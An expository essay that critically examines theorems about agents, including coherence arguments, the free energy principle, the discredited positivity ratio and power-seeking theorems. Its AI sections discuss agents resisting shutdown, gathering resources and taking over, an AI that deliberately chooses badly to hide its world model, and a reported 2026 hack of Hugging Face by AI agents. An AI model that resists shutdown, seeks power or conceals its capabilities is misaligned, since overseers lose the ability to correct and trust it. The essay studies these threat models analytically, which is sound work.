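The theorem by Richens and colleagues does not apply to a thermostat, which has only one goal, or to a propped-open door. They also proved that an agent can be optimal at goals about only the next step while its choices reveal nothing about *P*. Their result therefore distinguishes agents that must have a world model from agents that need not, which Conant and Ashby's theorem cannot do.

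They also tested what happens when the main assumption fails. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals. A simplified version of their method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This is useful evidence that the result still roughly holds when its conditions are only roughly true, though a 20-state environment is tiny.

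The conference version of the paper has a different title, *General agents need world models*. "Contain" fits the theorem better than "need", because the theorem shows that the agent's policy determines the probabilities, and Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that the agent uses them to plan. A table listing the right action for every goal and history would contain a world model in this sense, but not by Thobani's standard, which requires a genuine model to make predictions that the agent uses. Readers may also imagine something richer than a list of probabilities, since researchers now use "world model" for video generators and learned simulators as well, according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026).

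*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that cannot see the whole state and agents that act partly at random. For random agents, the proof requires *δ* to be below one half. This is because a robot in the door example that bet by tossing a coin would win half its bets, always at least half as many as the best possible robot, but its choices would reveal nothing about the door.

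Richens and colleagues hope that people can extract world models from capable AI systems and use them to check whether the systems' plans are safe. The most important bridging assumption for this use is that the AI really pursues the goals it is given during questioning. An AI that deliberately chose badly would not meet the theorem's condition, and the extracted model could be wrong about exactly what the AI was hiding.

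## Theories that fit every behaviour: expected utility and free energy

Richens and colleagues started with agents that already pursue goals. Some researchers concluded from an older theorem that very capable AI systems will pursue goals relentlessly. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximizing the average of some number, called its utility. The theorem is sound, but if utility can depend on anything, every possible behaviour maximizes some utility. The free energy principle, a theory of living things from neuroscience, faces a similar criticism. A good question to ask about both is which behaviours they would rule out.

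### Four axioms and a number

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which tests how rational language models are, uses the standard four axioms:

- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes *L* at least as much as *M*, and *M* at least as much as *N*, then it likes *L* at least as much as *N*.
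- **Independence:** if it prefers *L* to *M*, it still does when the same chance of a third lottery replaces part of each.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers *L* to *M* and *M* to *N*, some mixture of *L* and *N* is exactly as good as *M*.

An agent satisfies all four if and only if there is a utility function *u*, giving each outcome a number, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher value of *p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + …, its expected utility. This is a representation theorem, which shows that anything meeting its conditions can be described as if it had a given form. The agent does not have to store *u* or calculate anything.

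Suppose a traveller prefers flying to the train and the train to the bus. We can set the utility of flying at 1 and the bus at 0. If she is indifferent between taking the train for certain and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of flying and a 30 percent chance of the bus, the train has utility 0.7. The theorem now predicts a choice she has not yet made. She should prefer an even chance of flying or the train, which has utility 0.85, to an 80 percent chance of flying and a 20 percent chance of the bus, which has utility 0.8.

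People sometimes fail such tests. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known example in the 1950s. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many of the same people also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. No utility function for money allows both choices, because the first requires 0.11*u*($1m) to be greater than 0.10*u*($5m) + 0.01*u*($0) and the second requires it to be smaller.

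A defender of the theory can say that winning nothing after turning down a certain million is a different outcome from ordinary bad luck, because it brings regret. The two choices then no longer conflict. This may well be true of people, but if a theorist can always split outcomes in this way, the theory rules out no choice.

### Paying to go round in a circle

The usual argument for obeying the axioms is that agents who break them defeat themselves. Suppose a delivery robot has three docking stations. It prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will spend 1 percent of a full battery to move to a station it prefers. Starting at A with a full battery, it moves to C, then to B, then back to A, with 97 percent left. After 33 laps it is still at A, with 1 percent left. Economists call this a money pump, because a trader could extract cash from a person with circular preferences in the same way.

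No utility function for the stations fits this robot, because A would need a higher utility than B, B than C, and C than A. A robot that ranked A first, B second and C third would go to A and stay there.

The argument from money pumps to dangerous AI has five steps:

1. An agent that does not act as an expected utility maximizer will sometimes follow a plan that is worse, by its own preferences, than another it could have followed.
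2. A very capable AI system will avoid such plans.
3. So it will act as an expected utility maximizer.
4. Expected utility maximizers pursue goals in the world, and most goals give them reasons to gather resources and resist being switched off.
5. So a very capable AI system is likely to be dangerous if its goals are even slightly wrong.

Researchers call this a coherence argument. Grace (2021) reconstructs a similar one in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* and defines goal-directed behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

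### A robot that only twitches

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah (2018) objected to inferring goals from utility. One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. Suppose its arm moves left (L) or right (R) once a second, following a list of random numbers, and its first three movements are L, R, R. We can give every possible sequence of movements one point for each movement that matches the list.

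| Movements | Utility |
| --- | --- |
| LRR | 3 |
| LRL, LLR, RRR | 2 |
| LLL, RRL, RLR | 1 |
| RLL | 0 |

The robot gets the highest possible score, so it is a perfect utility maximizer. If it had moved differently, we could have written a different table that made it a perfect maximizer too. Shah's recipe works for any policy. Let *U*(*h*, *a*) be 1 if the policy would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise. The policy then scores 1 at every step, which is the maximum.

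The recipe works because the outcomes are whole histories instead of snapshots of the world. Three of the four axioms impose little constraint here, and any table of numbers satisfies the fourth, transitivity. The statement "this robot maximizes some utility function over histories" is therefore consistent with any behaviour, including that of the robot with circular preferences. If each move in the order A, C, B earns a point, that robot maximizes its utility by doing laps, even though they drain its battery.

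The twitching robot has no tendency to gather resources or resist being switched off. But a machine that planned ahead to twitch as many times as possible would have a reason to guard its power supply. Both machines maximize a utility function about twitching, but only the second compares plans.

Shah did not conclude that advanced AI will be safe. People may well build goal-directed systems on purpose, and a system that explicitly stores and maximizes a utility function would probably be goal-directed. But these are claims about engineers and their machines, and they do not follow from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

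### The axioms come first

The theorem also doesn't establish that incoherent agents defeat themselves. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed the axioms and derived the utility function, but did not prove that an agent must satisfy the axioms to avoid self-defeating plans. Defenders of the coherence argument therefore need a money-pump argument for each axiom, and critics say the one for completeness fails.

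Suppose someone has job offers in Oslo and Lisbon and prefers neither. If she is indifferent, an extra €10 a year in Oslo will make her prefer Oslo. If it doesn't, she finds the jobs incomparable, and her preferences are incomplete. She may have to pick one anyway, so an observer cannot tell from a single choice whether she was indifferent or found the jobs incomparable.

Suppose she holds the Oslo offer and swaps it for Lisbon, then swaps Lisbon for the Oslo job at €10 less. She has lost €10 a year for nothing. But her preferences permitted these swaps without requiring them. She can avoid the loss by refusing any option worse than one she has already turned down. Under this rule, once she has given up the original Oslo offer, she refuses the lower-paid one. If she can see the swaps coming and her strict preferences are transitive, the rule never makes her act against a preference.

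No single utility function for the jobs fits everything she might do. Some defenders reply that the rule is just a more complicated form of coherence. They have a point, because once she has swapped Oslo for Lisbon, she acts as if Lisbon were better than the reduced Oslo offer. But she might have accepted that same reduced offer over Lisbon if it had been her only offer from Oslo.

Money pumps still count against cycles like the robot's, but avoiding such cycles is a much weaker requirement than maximizing expected utility. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has published money-pump arguments for all four axioms, but the ones for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness.

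The dispute matters for how people design AI. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats incomplete preferences as necessary for a safe system. ("Non-Archimedean" utilities break the continuity axiom, for example by ruling out any added risk of disaster, however large the gain in convenience.) The paper also criticises the data developers use to align AI systems with human values, because the people who supply it usually have to choose which of two options they prefer. A perfectly rational person who finds the options incomparable can then appear to make mistakes.

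### Limiting what utility can depend on

One reply to Shah is to restrict the utility function. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) consider an agent that moves between states for a fixed number of steps and values only the final state.

The three docking stations show what this rules out. Suppose the robot decides once whether to stay or move to another station. It has three options at each of the three stations, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 policies. No interesting set of values explains the policy of staying wherever it starts. From A it could have reached B or C, so A must be at least as valuable as either. The same is true of B and C, so all three must be equally valuable, which makes every policy equally good. The same argument rules out the policy of moving from A to C, C to B and B to A.

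| What utility can depend on | Policies that fit, out of 27 |
| --- | --- |
| Everything the robot does | 27 |
| Only the final station, with the three not all equal | 21 |
| Only the final station, with one clear favourite | 3 |

If the robot has one clear favourite, the theory makes a strong prediction. An observer who sees the robot go from A to C can infer that it will also go from B to C, and that it will stay at C if it starts there.

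Wentworth and Lorell think of coherence as a constraint on agents that steer outcomes far in the future. An agent that follows long-term plans has to choose consistently between those outcomes, whether or not anyone tries to exploit it. They expect the theorem to extend to approximately optimal agents, though their proof does not cover agents that are uncertain about the current state.

This answers the objection that coherence is always empty. But it assumes that an AI system acts to bring about some distant result, which is a large part of what the original argument was supposed to prove.

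### Asking for a short utility function

Another reply is to allow any utility function but prefer those with short descriptions. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Description length is one way to look for such a connection.

For a robot that makes 1,000 random twitches, the utility function has to contain the whole list, which takes 1,000 bits and is no shorter than a plain record of what the robot did. Suppose instead that a robot has 1,000 docking stations and always goes to the same one. Listing its move from every station takes about 10,000 bits, but naming that station takes only about 10. The short description also predicts what the robot will do from stations where nobody has watched it.

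Shortness alone is not enough, because a robot that always twitches left also has a very short utility function, as does Shah's example of an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A". The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in. A better test combines the two replies by requiring a short utility function about results far from the agent. Few random policies would pass this test, and the twitching robot would not.

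### Training instead of theorems

Grace defends a weaker version of the original argument, claiming that coherence makes goal-directed behaviour more likely but does not rule out other kinds of behaviour. This version depends on some process pushing AI systems towards coherence, and the latest exchanges are about whether training does this.

In July 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), the goal of hacking the site came from an AI agent, not a human, and hundreds of other agents adopted it. Defenders of coherence arguments cited the attack as an example of what training produces. They say that when developers reward a system for later results, training removes behaviour that keeps returning to its starting point without achieving anything. They conclude that it hardly matters if some strange utility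 function over histories would fit such behaviour.

Critics accept this as a good reason to expect goal-directed AI, but point out that it is a claim about how developers train systems and doesn't follow from the theorem. They are right, and basing the argument on training improves it because people can then test it. For example, it predicts that rewarding a system for completing long tasks will make it go in circles less often than training it only to imitate text.

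*Utility Engineering* (2025) asked language models to choose between described outcomes, and found that larger models' preferences had fewer cycles and fitted a utility function better. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) sets out a test of whether a single ranking of seven moral principles agrees with at least half of a model's judgements, for every pair of principles, about which violation is worse. Seven principles make 21 pairs, so there are 2,097,152 possible patterns of majority judgements, and only 5,040 of them fit a ranking. If coin tosses decided the majority judgement for each pair, the result would fit a ranking about once in 416 attempts.

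A model can fail these tests because the experimenters set the list of outcomes in advance. But the tests measure answers to questions, and a model could rank outcomes very consistently without acting to bring about the ones it ranks highest. The further claim that most goals would lead an agent to seek power relies on separate theorems about optimal policies.

### Minimizing surprise

The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed the free energy principle as a theory of the brain. In *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) he extended it to anything that stays distinct from its surroundings. Roughly, such a thing acts as if it were predicting its surroundings and trying to avoid surprise.

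The central quantity is called variational free energy. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) warns that it is not a physical free energy, in spite of the name. If *s* is what the system senses and *η* is the hidden cause, then

*F* = Σ *q*(*η*) ln [*q*(*η*) / *p*(*η*, *s*)]

Here *p* is a model of how likely each combination of cause and sensation is, *q* is the system's current belief about the cause, and the sum runs over all possible causes. *F* is never lower than −ln *p*(*s*), which measures how surprising the sensation is. The two are equal when *q* is the belief given by Bayes' rule.

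Suppose someone in a windowless room hears drumming on the roof. It rains a quarter of the time. She hears drumming 90 percent of the time when it rains and 10 percent of the time when it is dry.

| Her belief that it is raining | Free energy |
| --- | --- |
| 25 percent | 1.75 |
| 50 percent | 1.35 |
| 75 percent | 1.20 |

Bayes' rule gives 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.075), or 75 percent, so the correct belief has the lowest free energy. In active inference, Friston's theory of action, a creature can also lower its free energy by changing what it senses. Someone whose model predicts that she will be warm can make the prediction true by putting on a coat.

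A modeller who can choose any *p* has as much freedom as Shah had in choosing a utility function. To describe the twitching robot, the modeller can choose a *p* in which the robot confidently expects its own next twitch, so each twitch keeps surprise low. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026), which tries to connect the free energy principle with a theory of consciousness, identifies this kind of generality as the core of the criticism of the principle.

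### The boundary between inside and outside

Friston's claim to generality depends on Markov blankets. A blanket is a set of boundary states that screens the inside of a system from the outside. If *μ* stands for the internal states, *η* for the external ones and *b* for the blanket, the condition is

*p*(*μ*, *η* | *b*) = *p*(*μ* | *b*) *p*(*η* | *b*)

A boundary is a Markov blanket if, once we know its state, learning about the inside gives us no more information about the outside. Friston argued that such blankets arise wherever things affect one another only at short range, which covers almost everything, from cells to stones.

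Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues objected in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022) that the literature confuses two kinds of blanket. One is a statistical pattern in a model, which Judea Pearl introduced as a tool for reasoning with probabilities. The other is supposed to be a real boundary, such as a cell membrane, that also controls which way influences flow. Finding the first kind in a model does not show that the modelled thing has the second. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), agreed that confusing the two is a danger but preferred a continuum between them to a sharp division. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) went further than Bruineberg and colleagues, arguing that even the second kind does not do what the principle's supporters need.

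There is also a mathematical problem. Suppose the temperature *b* of a corridor fluctuates at random, and the rooms on either side, at temperatures *x* and *y*, drift towards it:

d*b*/d*t* = −*b* + noise

d*x*/d*t* = *b* − *x* + noise

d*y*/d*t* = *b* − *y* + noise

The three sources of noise are independent and equally strong, and the rooms are connected only through the corridor. Over time, the rooms' temperatures have a correlation of 0.33. This falls to 0.2 when we compare only moments at which the corridor had the same temperature, whereas it would fall to zero if the corridor were a blanket. Some correlation remains because both rooms' temperatures still depend partly on how warm the corridor was earlier, which we can't work out from its present temperature.

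Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), studied weakly coupled linear systems with random noise. They showed that blankets are not the norm in these systems and require sparse connections. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, replied that their derivations were largely correct but not fatal to the principle, and conjectured that a version about whole paths would work where the version about momentary states fails. Considering whole paths does help with the corridor, because someone who knows its complete temperature record learns nothing about one room from the other. But a boundary's whole history contains far more information than its present state, so the condition is also much easier to meet in this example.

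Other defenders have changed how the boundary is defined. Critics had pointed out that flames and organisms constantly exchange matter with their surroundings. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) argues that much of this criticism applies only to fixed Markov blankets, and proposes blankets that can move.

### Spots that divide and die

In *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* (October 2026), Pearson tested the blanket condition on a simulation of two reacting chemicals. The chemicals form spots that grow, divide, compete for food and die, so the spots seem good candidates for having blankets. Pearson compared the average concentration of one chemical in a spot's core with that in a ring just outside the spot. The proposed blanket was the flow of both chemicals across the spot's boundary.

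| What the observer knows | Remaining dependence between inside and outside (nats) |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing about the boundary | 0.075 |
| The flow across the boundary | 0.130 |
| The concentrations at the boundary | 0.061 |

A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. A perfect blanket would reduce the dependence to zero, but knowing the flow raised it by 73 percent. According to Pearson, this happens because the flow depends on the concentrations on both sides. Similarly, the weights of two children may be unrelated, but if we know that the children balance on a seesaw, we can work out one child's weight from the other's.

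The result does not prove that the spots have no blanket. Pearson used averages, and some other division of the full simulation might screen the inside from the outside. A band of the surrounding chemicals about as thick as a spot's radius did screen a spot from everything beyond it. But as Pearson notes, any field with short-range effects would do the same, so this is not evidence that the spots infer anything. Pearson also kept the flow as the chosen blanket after it failed, because searching for a variable that works would be the after-the-fact fitting that critics complain about. Few other tests of the principle have given it as much chance to fail.

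### Does a principle have to be falsifiable?

Many defenders think such tests miss the purpose of a principle. Friston has compared the free energy principle with Hamilton's principle of stationary action, from which physicists derive equations of motion. Nobody tests Hamilton's principle by itself. A physicist adds a formula for the energies of a pendulum and gets a prediction that someone with a stopwatch can refute. Likewise, a neuroscientist can use the free energy principle to build a model of how people respond to unexpected sounds, then test the model on brain recordings.

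This is a fair defence of the models, but their success supports the principle only if the principle ruled out rival models. We can check this as we did for Thom's theorem, by removing the principle and seeing whether the model changes. If the neuroscientist could have assumed, without the principle, that the brain roughly follows Bayes' rule, the recordings support that assumption and are not evidence about cells or stones. Hamilton's principle is in a better position because physicists limit what the energy formula can contain, and one short formula often covers many experiments.

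Both theories have reached AI safety. In a survey inviting mathematicians into the field, Levine describes agents both as utility maximizers and as active predictors, and calls for definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough that both can be measured. The difference between goals and beliefs matters for safety. Levine imagines a drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map marks a motorway as the customer's address. Someone who saw only the landing could equally well say that the drone had a correct map and preferred motorways, and either theory can fit both explanations. An engineer can separate them by correcting the map and sending the drone out again. If it still lands on the motorway, the map was not the only problem.

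## Theorems used without their conditions: the positivity ratio and power-seeking

Anyone can use a theorem's formula without checking whether its conditions hold. Two psychologists calculated a "positivity ratio" from equations for heated fluids but never showed that the equations describe emotions. The theorems about AI systems seeking power are harder to judge, because their proofs are valid and the dispute is about how far they apply to the systems that developers train.

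### A threshold for flourishing

In 2005, Barbara Fredrickson and Marcial Losada reported in the journal American Psychologist that people flourish when their ratio of positive to negative emotions is between 2.9013 and 11.6346. They applied the lower figure to individuals, couples and groups of any size. By April 2013, other scholars had cited the paper 322 times, and Fredrickson had promised readers "the 3-to-1 ratio that will change your life" in the subtitle of her paperback.

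Fredrickson and Losada also had survey data, in which flourishing college students had an average ratio of 3.2, against 2.3 for the others. But two averages can't locate a threshold, because the same averages could occur if well-being rose smoothly with the ratio. The threshold came from a mathematical model. *The Complex Dynamics of Wishful Thinking* (Brown, Sokal and Friedman, 2013) traced that model through two earlier papers.

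In the 1990s, Losada ran a laboratory at the computer services company EDS, where observers behind one-way mirrors watched the meetings of 60 business teams of eight. They coded remarks as positive or negative, as focused on self or others, and as inquiry or advocacy. Losada also counted each team's "nexi", which seem to have been pairs of members whose behaviour rose and fell together. High-performing teams averaged 32 nexi, medium-performing teams 22 and low-performing teams 18.

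He then modelled the meetings with equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz had published in 1963 as a simplified description of convection:

d*X*/d*t* = *σ*(*Y* − *X*)

d*Y*/d*t* = *rX* − *Y* − *XZ*

d*Z*/d*t* = *XY* − *bZ*

In a fluid, *X*, *Y* and *Z* describe motion and temperature differences, and *r* measures how strongly the fluid tends to convect. At low *r*, the fluid comes to rest or settles into a steady flow. Above a critical value, the steady flows become unstable and the motion is chaotic, meaning it never settles and tiny initial differences grow rapidly. Losada used *X* for inquiry and advocacy, *Y* for others and self, *Z* for "emotional space" and *r* for the number of nexi. He and Fredrickson later equated chaos with flourishing.

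### Where 2.9013 came from

The calculation has three steps:

1. The critical value of *r* is *σ*(*σ* + *b* + 3)/(*σ* − *b* − 1). With *σ* = 10 and *b* = 8/3, it is 24.7368.
2. To convert *r* into a positivity ratio, subtract 17 and divide by *b*. Losada and Emily Heaphy had introduced this formula in 2004.
3. The result is (24.7368 − 17) × 3/8 = 2.9013.

None of these constants came from measuring emotions. The geophysicist Barry Saltzman chose *σ* = 10 and *b* = 8/3 in 1962 as convenient illustrations, and Lorenz kept them. With *σ* = 16 the equations produce very similar chaos, but Brown and colleagues calculated that the critical ratio would then be 4.1655. The 17 is one more than 16, the value Losada used to start his simulations. The starting value has no effect on when steady flow becomes unstable, yet starting at 15 would have raised the critical ratio to 3.28.

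Losada and Heaphy's formula gave ratios of 5.625, 1.875 and 0.375 for the three kinds of team, close to the observed ratios of 5.614, 1.855 and 0.363. This match shows at most that three averages lie near a straight line, which has no threshold and can be drawn without the physics of convection.

The formula also fails for couples. If nexi are ordered pairs of people, as Brown and colleagues tentatively infer, a couple can have at most two nexi. The formula then gives a positivity ratio of −5.6 or lower, but a ratio of two counts can't be negative.

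The upper limit of 11.6346 seems to rest on a further mistake, the belief that chaos ends when *r* reaches about 48. Chaos continues until *r* is at least about 200, except in many narrow ranges where the motion repeats regularly.

### Five conditions for using the equations

Brown and colleagues list five conditions that a modeller should meet before using differential equations like these.

| Condition | Losada's meetings |
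| --- | --- |
| The variables have precise definitions and change smoothly | Losada never specified whether *X* and *Y* were ratios or differences, and published no record of how they changed |
| Nothing else has much influence on them | He gave no argument |
| Chance plays little part | He gave no argument |
| Their rate of change depends only on their present values | He gave no argument, and people remember what happened earlier in a meeting |
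| There are reasons for these particular equations | His reasons would fit many other equations equally well |

The first condition is already a serious problem. Lorenz's *X* and *Y* alternate between positive and negative values, but a ratio of remarks can't be negative. A difference between numbers of remarks can be, but its size depends on whether the observer counts remarks per minute or per hour, and Lorenz's variables have no units. Losada originally defined *Z* as the ratio of positive to negative remarks. For the best teams, the equations make *Z* swing repeatedly between about 10 and 50, which is implausible for any business meeting.

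A modeller can also guess the equations and then test them against strong data, which Brown and colleagues accept as a legitimate shortcut. Losada wrote that his model matched the general characteristics of his teams' behaviour over time, but he didn't publish the data needed to check this.

He did offer an analogy with fluids. Good teams worked in a "buoyant" atmosphere and bad ones in a "viscous" one, and Lorenz's *r* is related to buoyancy and viscosity. Brown and colleagues replied that one could equally call a team "sparky" and predict its emotions from the physics of electric sparks. Shannon had warned in 1956 against this kind of translation between fields. The model had less justification than Zeeman's cusp models, which lacked a known potential function but at least used a theorem about jumps to describe jumps.

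### What the journal withdrew

In 2013, *American Psychologist* published a correction that withdrew the mathematical model and the two critical ratios but not the rest of the paper. Fredrickson accepted in her reply, *Updated Thinking on Positivity Ratios*, that there were good reasons to question the mathematics, but she maintained that other evidence still linked higher ratios to flourishing, up to a point. Brown, Sokal and Friedman answered her in *The persistence of wishful thinking* (2014). They had disputed the claim that something special happens at a particular ratio, but had never disputed that a higher ratio is usually better.

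*Positive psychology and romantic scientism* (2014) replied to other commentators, including Stephen Guastello, the defender of catastrophe theory, who argued that nonlinear models in psychology are widespread and testable. This may well be true in general, but it doesn't justify a model whose author never published the data needed to test it.

Some psychologists now use the ratio without a threshold. *From wisdom to efficacy*, a study of university students, treats it as a continuous measure and repeats the analysis with the difference between positive and negative scores. The second calculation is a sensible precaution because the ratio depends on how the answers are numbered. Suppose a student rates her positive feelings 4 and her negative feelings 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, so her ratio is 2. If the same five answers were numbered 0 to 4, her scores would be 3 and 1, and her ratio would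 be 3. The difference is 2 on either scale. A threshold near 3 is therefore meaningful only if the scale is specified.

The old claim also still appeared in print after the correction. *The Role of Adolescents' Personal and Social Resources*, a study of teenagers during the pandemic, repeats that people move from languishing to flourishing at a positivity ratio of about 3 to 1, though it adds that researchers have questioned whether any ideal ratio exists.

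### Measuring power

The coherence argument for dangerous AI assumed instrumental convergence, the idea that most goals give an agent reasons to gather resources and resist being switched off. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of it for idealised agents.

Their agent lives in a world with finitely many states. Each of its actions leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A reward function *R* gives every state a number, and a discount rate *γ* between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, so a reward *t* steps away counts *γ*ᵗ times as much as one now. *V*\*(*s*) is the total discounted reward that the best possible policy would collect from state *s*. The power of that state is

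POWER(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × the average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

POWER roughly measures how well an agent could do from a state, averaged over many possible goals. These goals are reward functions drawn from a distribution that the modeller chooses. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, and the factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1.

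Suppose a robot can switch itself off for good or go through a door. Behind the door, it can choose a charging dock or a library, and it stays forever in the one it chooses. Each of the three final states gets a reward drawn independently and uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Being off has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. Standing behind the door has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

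If the robot gives most weight to long-run reward, it should head for the final state with the highest reward. Each of the three final states is equally likely to be that one, so the door is the best choice two-thirds of the time.

### Swapping the rewards

Turner and colleagues took any set of rewards and counted the ways of assigning them to the states, so they did not need to assume that rewards are independent. For example, rewards of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to three states, one each, in six ways.

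| Off | Dock | Library | Best first move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Switch off |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Switch off |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Door |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Door |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Door |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Door |

If an assignment makes switching off best, swapping the rewards of "off" and "dock" makes the door best. Different assignments stay different after the swap, so at least as many favour the door as favour switching off. The same argument works in larger worlds if the possibilities one choice leaves open include a relabelled copy of those the other leaves open. In Pac-Man, for example, dying immediately leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible endings. Most reward functions therefore make it best not to die at once, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real score.

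The choice that gives more POWER is not by definition the better one. Suppose one-way doors lead from a first room to a second and from the second to a third, and a robot can enter either the first or the second. Entering the first gives it more POWER, 3/4 against 2/3, because it can still reach all three rooms. But the first room is the best place to stay only one time in three, and otherwise entering it wastes a step. Turner and colleagues give an example with the same numbers in an appendix.

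Alexander Turner had been stricter about an earlier version of the work. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, he called one of the relationships he had shown "a bit tautological" because both sides depended on the same variable, and said he would soften his language. Like McDermott before him, he also warned, in *danger of suggestive terminology*, against reading meaning into technical terms because of their names. If POWER were called G4, a writer would have to tell readers that an agent can seek it without harming anyone, as a robot does when it stays switched on to save whales.

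### Checking the conditions

A useful test of any applied theorem is to check whether anyone has observed each of its assumptions in the real system, and to recalculate the conclusion without each one. For the positivity ratio, changing one arbitrary constant moved the threshold from 2.9 to 4.2. The table applies the test to the claim that the robot should choose the door two times in three.

| Assumption | Trained neural networks | The robot without it |
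| --- | --- | --- |
| The policy is optimal | Rarely true of hard tasks | A robot that picks at random among final states worth at least 5 still chooses the door two times in three |
| Rewards are independent | Unknown | If the dock and the library always have equal rewards, the door is best one time in two |
| Being off is a single state | Depends on how the modeller divides up the world | If being off consists of eight states that the robot can choose between, the door is best one time in five |
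| Every assignment of rewards is equally likely | Developers try to make some goals much likelier than others | The door can be best always, never or anything in between |

Turner and colleagues also assumed that the agent sees the complete state of its world, but a chatbot or a robot with a camera sees only part of its world. They acknowledged that learned policies are rarely optimal and wrote that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

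Later work showed that optimality is the least important of the theorems' conditions. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the results on POWER to near-optimal policies. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with "retargetability". Roughly, a way of making decisions is retargetable if changing its settings can easily redirect it from one set of outcomes to a larger set. A robot that always heads for the worst final state is retargetable, and it too would choose the door in four of the table's six assignments.

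This makes the theorem more general, but it also shows how much the result depends on counting outcomes. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) illustrates this with an example called Dreamland. An engineer replaces the single "off" state with a large network of states that the agent can never leave. There it can only do harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either power-seeking has an easy fix, or a sensible agent would value all the dream states about equally, in which case counting them was a mistake.

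Defenders can reply that an agent with goals in the outside world would not care which sheep it counted, but would care about the difference between a dock and a library. This is a good reply, but it relies on an assumption about what the agent wants, and the theorem was attractive partly because it seemed to require no such assumption.

### From most rewards to a particular agent

The last assumption in the table is the most important. Thorstad describes a choice between helping an old lady and robbing, blackmailing or murdering her. Three-quarters of the ways to assign four different values to these outcomes rank a crime highest, but a decent person is not 75 percent likely to commit one. A person's values come from upbringing rather than a random shuffle, and developers don't pick an AI system's goals by shuffling values either.

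Turner himself argued in 2022 that reward is not the optimization target, meaning that a network trained with rewards need not end up trying to get them. He and Tadepalli speculated that different reward settings would nevertheless train different goals into a network, in which case their theorem might still apply.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to account for training in the mathematics. They considered only goals for which an agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted the agent's behaviour equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

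Suppose that a trained agent enters a completely new situation in which one action would shut it down. The rewards of states it has never visited made no difference in training, so swapping them gives another goal that fits the training just as well. Krakovna and Kramar count the reward for shutdown only once, while an agent that stays on can return to a state and collect its reward repeatedly. Shutdown can therefore be best only if its reward is higher than that of every state the agent could revisit often enough. Swapping shutdown's reward with that of any such state makes staying on best. With *n* of these states, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is at least 90 percent when there are nine.

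Krakovna and Kramar list the simplifying assumptions that the proof needs. The agent must learn a goal, and training must pick that goal at random from those that fit. The numbers of states and actions must be finite, no reward can be negative, and the agent must give enough weight to later rewards. The agent must also be unable to return from the new situation to any state it saw in training, which is a drastic requirement for a system that handles ordinary work.

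The conclusion depends on that last assumption. Suppose an agent can shut down or stay forever in one of two other states, the three rewards are −1, −2 and −3 in some order, and *γ* = 0.9. Shutting down gives a total discounted reward of at least −2.7, while staying on gives at most −9. Shutdown is therefore optimal under all six assignments. A goal of finishing a task as quickly as possible can have this form, since every extra step lowers the total reward. Krakovna and Kramar ask for further work on how likely their assumptions are to hold.

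### From avoiding shutdown to taking over

Even an agent that resists shutdown might not try to take control of the world. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that far-sighted optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others. They also said they did not yet understand when seeking POWER takes power away from others.

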